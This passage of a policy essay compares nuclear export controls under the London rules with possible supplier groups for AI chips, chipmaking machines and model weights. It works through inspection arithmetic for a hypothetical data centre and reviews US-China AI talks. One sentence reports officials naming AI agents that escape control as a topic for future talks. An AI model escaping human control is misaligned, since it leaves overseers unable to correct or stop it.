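| Number of suppliers | Few for sensitive plants, more for dual-use goods | One to three firms at many steps | Tens of frontier developers, and anyone with a copy |
| Ease of listing | Physical features, such as purity | Measurable speed, though designers can stay just below a limit | Training compute is measurable, but dangerous abilities may appear only in testing |
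| Visibility of use | Inspectors can measure nuclear material | Large sites are visible, but their computations are not | Very low |
| Ease of copying | Difficult, though capable states have managed it | Very difficult | Almost free |
| Obsolescence | Slow, since a 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium | A few years | Newer models soon overtake old ones, which keep their abilities |
| Substitutes | Home-built plants and other routes to a bomb | Chinese chips, rented computing and more efficient training | Comparable published models |

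Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Each facility takes a hard-to-make input and turns it into something with both harmless and dangerous uses. But chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they can nuclear material, and inspectors lack one of their main ways of checking a country's records.

Chips also have features that would help a suppliers' group. A control list could leave almost all of the semiconductor trade unrestricted, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022. Training a leading model also takes a large site with a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were as large as one used to train GPT-4, which probably drew more than 100 megawatts. Satellites can find most such sites, though a government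 might hide one underground.

Rapid obsolescence gives chip suppliers some leverage. Belfield points out that a buyer cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long, because it needs each new generation to keep up. The suppliers could therefore threaten to withhold the next delivery, whereas a country that has received a centrifuge plant can keep running it. But the list of controlled chips also goes out of date, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such lists at least once a year. If a chip group copied the nuclear suppliers' requirement for unanimity, one member could hold up every revision.

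Model weights have no close nuclear equivalent, because someone who downloads them has the finished product, while a country that obtains a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Running the model also takes far less computing power than its developer needed to train it.

### A data centre for Veltania

Suppose Veltania orders a data centre with 50,000 H100 chips from a group of suppliers that has adopted rules similar to the London rules. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw about 75 megawatts. At 40 percent efficiency, it could perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Framework's threshold for a controlled model, in about 58 days.

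| London device | What it might mean here | Could anyone check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Veltania promises to train no model above an agreed size without safety tests, and to serve no barred customers | Only in part, because inspectors cannot reliably tell what a site is training |
| Listed items | The rules apply to chips above a set performance | Yes, from specifications and serial numbers |
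| Inspection | Inspectors count the chips and examine how Veltania uses them | The count, yes; the use, only in part |
| Retransfer consent | Veltania asks before passing on chips, computing time or models trained there | Chips, largely; computing time, through customer records; models, hardly at all |
| Consultation | Suppliers share refusals and discuss suspected breaches | Yes, if governments agree to do it |

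Counting the chips is the easiest part. If Veltania had secretly moved 5 percent of them, or 2,500 chips, an inspector who checked 100 randomly chosen positions would have a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If only 50 chips were gone, the chance would be about 10 percent, but 50 chips are of little use for training a leading model. This supports Belfield's view that random audits would be enough, provided Veltania could not show inspectors fake chips or move real ones around during the visit.

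Checking what the chips do is much harder. An electricity meter shows that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Sastry and colleagues think governments would probably find monitoring the computations with current techniques too intrusive to accept. They and Belfield suggest cryptographic methods that could confirm a few facts about a computation without revealing its content, but an international agreement could not yet rely on these methods.

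Under project conditions, the rules would cover the 50,000 chips and any model trained on them. If Veltania also owned a data centre with Chinese chips, it could move its ordinary customers to the supplied site and use the Chinese chips for the work it had promised not to do there. Imported fuel freed Indian uranium for weapons in much the same way.

Full-scope conditions would cover every large data centre in Veltania, whoever made the chips. But AI computing, unlike uranium enrichment, can be done over the internet, so Veltanian companies could still rent computing power abroad. The conditions would therefore have to apply to Veltania's companies as well as its territory, and data centres in other countries would have to report on those companies. Belfield's agreement is closer to full-scope than to project conditions, because it requires an assessment of a country's whole system of regulation.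 Neither kind of condition would cover a model that someone in Veltania had downloaded.

### Objections and replies

The London suppliers already agreed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear explosive, and they could rely on the IAEA's inspectors. AI suppliers have no such agreement and no such inspectors. O'Keefe admits that what safety standards should contain is an open question, partly because researchers do not yet know how to solve all the problems of AI safety. Belfield thinks an agency could grow out of the government institutes that already test models. He notes that the IAEA agreed on its model for full-scope safeguards only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

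Suppliers could begin with something simpler, such as a shared list of barred customers. But buyers would have reason to ask whether the group existed to prevent harm or to keep its members ahead. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, recommended safeguards for data centres in the Gulf so that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would not overtake the United States in compute. Nuclear suppliers had a better answer to this concern, because they could tell customers that inspections protected them from their neighbours' bombs.

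Commercial interest is another obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment warned that overly strict controls would cut American firms off from major markets and that loose ones would let large-scale smuggling continue. A common rule can reassure the Netherlands and Japan that neither will take the other's orders. It does less to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose government agreed to take a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China. The nuclear group could not stop Russia from interpreting its rules loosely, and a chip group would depend even more on its largest member.

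More efficient training also weakens any fixed limit. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that first required 29,000 H100s for 100 days would require about 450 after four years, fewer than the roughly 750 at which the American remote-access rule begins. Suppliers could lower the limit, but they would then be policing many ordinary businesses. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute mainly affect when a capability spreads, and argue that governments should use the delay to build defences. Belfield would raise his threshold over time so that it covered only the frontier, but it would then exclude older models that are still dangerous.

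Countries that the group refuses will object, as developing countries did to the nuclear suppliers. Belfield expects complaints about an unfair divide, particularly from large buyers such as the Gulf states. He answers that present controls already divide countries, and that his agreement would at least offer those outside a way to join. O'Keefe would compensate members for accepting restrictions, though he recognises that a country might take the shared chips and model weights and then leave.

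A proposal in Belfield's paper would make these complaints harder to answer. He suggests that the United States and its allies could build frontier AI jointly and get first, perhaps exclusive, claim on the newest chips. Others would receive older chips later. The cartel charge would be much stronger against a group that kept the best chips for its own project than it was against the nuclear suppliers.

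### Is China like France or the Soviet Union?

In the 1970s France was a supplier outside the main treaty, and its looser terms could undo the other suppliers' restraint. China could play a similar role if Huawei sells chips to countries that the group refuses. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that China was ordering few H200 chips while it built its own, and was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). O'Keefe writes that if China catches up, a group without it would be seriously weakened.

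But France was an ally, and the London group was not meant to deny it reactors. Washington could win French cooperation by promising consensus, confidentiality and no retroactive decisions. China would presumably ask for an end to the chip controls in return for its cooperation, and agreeing to that would defeat the purpose of the controls.

The Soviet Union is a closer comparison in one respect, because it was America's main rival but also wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet Union through COCOM while working with it in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They could in principle do the same with China, denying it chips through one group and cooperating with it through another against dangers both sides fear.

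The dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 follows this pattern. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence".

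Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A similar shared fear brought the Soviet Union to London. In November he added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

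The US-China dialogue on AI is still far from a suppliers' group. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support. As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

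Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The two governments disagree about wider rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

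China is therefore unlike either country on chips. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons in 1975, so the London rules did not threaten its arsenal. China is the main target of the chip controls and may become the main alternative supplier. The Soviet comparison is more useful for dangerous uses of models, which could harm both governments.

### A group for chips

The five governments that Belfield names could form a chip suppliers' group without inventing any new technology. They could agree on a list of controlled exports, tell each other which sales they refuse, and consult before approving a sale that another member had turned down. Because China would be the group's main target and not a member, the group would resemble COCOM more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. O'Keefe expects the group to start this way, and thinks members may later want procedures to check "the unilateral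 impulses of more powerful member states".

Chipmaking machines would be the best place for a group of AI suppliers to start. Few companies make them, they took decades to develop, and they need servicing, which gives suppliers some control after delivery. Better training methods do not help a country build these machines, although they let it do more with the chips it has.

The main obstacle is that the United States has so often reversed its chip rules. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have more reason to join if the United States agreed to consult them before loosening its rules as well as before tightening them. That commitment would limit American freedom to bargain with China over chips.

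### A group for models

Companies that keep their weights private could agree to test models for the same dangers, limit risky functions to approved users, and warn one another about customers they had refused. Such an agreement would be a no-undercut rule for access to models. It would not require governments to inspect data centres, but it would work only while no comparable model was available to download.

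Most of the London measures do not work for published weights. A supplier cannot track down every copy to inspect it, or require users to get consent before passing the weights on. Restraint has to come before publication, so suppliers would need to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and an agreement without them would mostly restrict its own members. The planned exchange on testing models before release is a small step towards such an agreement, but neither government has promised to stop a company from publishing a model that fails the tests.
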